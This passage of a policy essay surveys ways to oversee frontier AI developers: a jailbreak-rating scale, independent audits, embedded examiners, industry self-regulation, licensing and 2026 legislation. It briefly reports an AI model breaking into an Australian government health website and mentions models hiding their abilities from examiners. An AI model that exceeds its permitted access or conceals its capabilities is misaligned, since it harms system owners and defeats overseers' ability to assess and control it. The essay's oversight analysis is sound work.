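An AI developer's own checks can have consequences. OpenAI wrote in its November account of its safety process that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the consequence, so it could relax both if a competitor got ahead.

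Developers have begun to write some common standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, the scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

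The scale measures what an attacker gains over tools already available. The same jailbreak could score 3 in 2026 and 0 in 2028 if other tools offered the same help by then. The score is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator could not use it as a fixed limit on danger.

### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for independent examiners. It calls for private auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions.

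Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At level 2, they see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models and level 2 soon for the leading ones, but say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

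An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when those conditions change. For the example agent, a finding might lapse as soon as the company added a tool or replaced the model. Automatic checks would monitor for such changes between full audits.

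Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could gain from a rule that required audits. Somebody else should therefore decide who qualifies as an auditor, though the authors' potential gain doesn't make the proposal wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

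### Examiners inside the company

Some proposals would place examiners inside AI companies, because an auditor who visits once a year may arrive after a dangerous test has finished. Anthropic has begun to give METR researchers access similar to that of its employees, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper with no named author or publisher, proposes federal examiners instead. Government agencies would sort AI models by hazard, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level within six months. Examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard. A company that concealed serious risks could face penalties.

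The paper covers who examines a model, what access they have and what standard they apply well, but is weaker on what follows a failed check. It doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a company from training or releasing a model that failed. It discusses penalties mainly for military and intelligence uses, and they apply to dishonesty or recklessness. A company could therefore be open about a weak safeguard and still train or release the model.

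Examiners who work inside a company get earlier warnings, but they can become sympathetic to it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, and congressional investigators later criticised the conflict of interest. Federal examiners would be more independent than those employees, particularly if they moved to a different company every few years.

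### Peer review and self-regulation

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear firms set up a peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other firms' plants, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. Executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account.

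INPO's members had strong reasons to cooperate. They believed another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, and most of them served different regions and did not compete for customers. If a firm ignored its peers, a government regulator could close its plant. AI companies may also fear a public backlash against all of them, but they compete directly and guard their methods. They could start by sharing information about contractors, test set-ups and attacks, which would help prevent common-cause failures without revealing how they train their models.

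A stronger version would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency. Most firms that trade with the public must join FINRA, pay its fees and follow its rules, and it can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could pay higher salaries than a government department and, unlike a voluntary association, could act against a company that refused to cooperate. It would need the same government oversight, because companies that fund their own regulator have an interest in keeping it weak.

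### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had approved it, as with a new medicine. Some developers now support a partial version. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed independent evaluations and a government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, according to *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* in The Indian Express. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

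Approval before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would apply checks earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics told Common Dreams that this would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

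A waiting period produces new evidence only if somebody uses it to test the model, not just to prepare the next one. In 60 days, the example agent could complete 60,000 tasks. If none failed, that would support the claim that its failure rate is below one in 20,000.

### The law in late 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate such a model itself, demand access to it, fine the developer and order the model off the market, though developers still do most of the checking.

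The American federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June, a presidential order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviews before release are reasonable but objects that this one has no published criteria. During the same period, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Developers can therefore face severe consequences without being able to look up the standard they have to meet.

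In September, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Two weeks earlier, campaign organisations including ARI (2026) had argued in an open letter to the Senate that voluntary access would fall short without binding standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

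Senators have discussed stronger rules. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a draft that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release, according to *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* (MeriTalk).

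The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of such a law. But President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers hard to achieve at current levels of concern (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

California has gone further than the federal government. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Two newer laws begin to address this by creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory and let the state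 order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Other countries are at an earlier stage. On 10 November, Australia announced a new regulator, compulsory independent evaluations and "significant penalties", but it has not yet drafted the law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). An OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health website in June. The company reported this only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists several gaps in the country's rules, including no legal powers to get access to models, no independent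 verification of safety claims and no power to stop dangerous systems.

### Who pays the examiner

Lorica opposes copying credit rating agencies, which gave high grades to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He prefers a model like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products against independent standards. But manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for those tests, so the rating agencies can't have failed only because companies paid them, and the freedom to choose a lenient examiner also matters.

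A developer can mislead the public even when its auditors are honest, by hiring several and publishing only the best result. This has the same effect as repeating a test until the model passes. Brundage and colleagues would therefore restrict companies from shopping for auditors, require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A regulator could also assign the auditor and pay it from a fee charged to every developer. A regulator that serves the industry's interests might still assign lenient auditors, which is a reason to publish at least a summary of every audit.

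### Whether governments can find the experts

Lorica also doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand AI. Developers can pay them far more, and an examiner who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to criticise it.

The government may need only a modest number of examiners, because rules like those Anthropic proposed would cover only a handful of companies. Ten examiners at each of eight companies would be 80 people, whereas medicines regulators have to inspect thousands of factories. Not all the examiners would have to be AI researchers. An experienced safety engineer who didn't know how to train a model could still have asked why an alert on 27 June did not stop OpenAI's test. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder, and the government would probably have to borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits to do it.

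### Rules that preserve weak tests

A test written into law may stay there after researchers have found a better one, and developers may learn to pass it without making their models safer. A regulator could respond by keeping the questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI companies competed on either public or secret tests. Secrecy brought test scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests, but moved them further apart on a few. Because this was a simulation, the result is only a hypothesis about real markets.

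De Mooy suggests that the government publish the capability level that triggers a review but keep the detailed tests secret. Export controls on encryption work in a similar way. Developers would know when they faced a review, and the regulator could replace a weak test without a new law. The law could then state only who may change the tests, how often they must review them, and what result it requires, such as a limit on serious accidents.

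Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, because the science is too young. Air travel took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. This is a good reason not to certify models as safe, but an examiner may still be able to show that a model is unsafe. In 2026, an outsider with access could have used existing methods to find both the contractor's open internet connection and the unanswered alerts at OpenAI.
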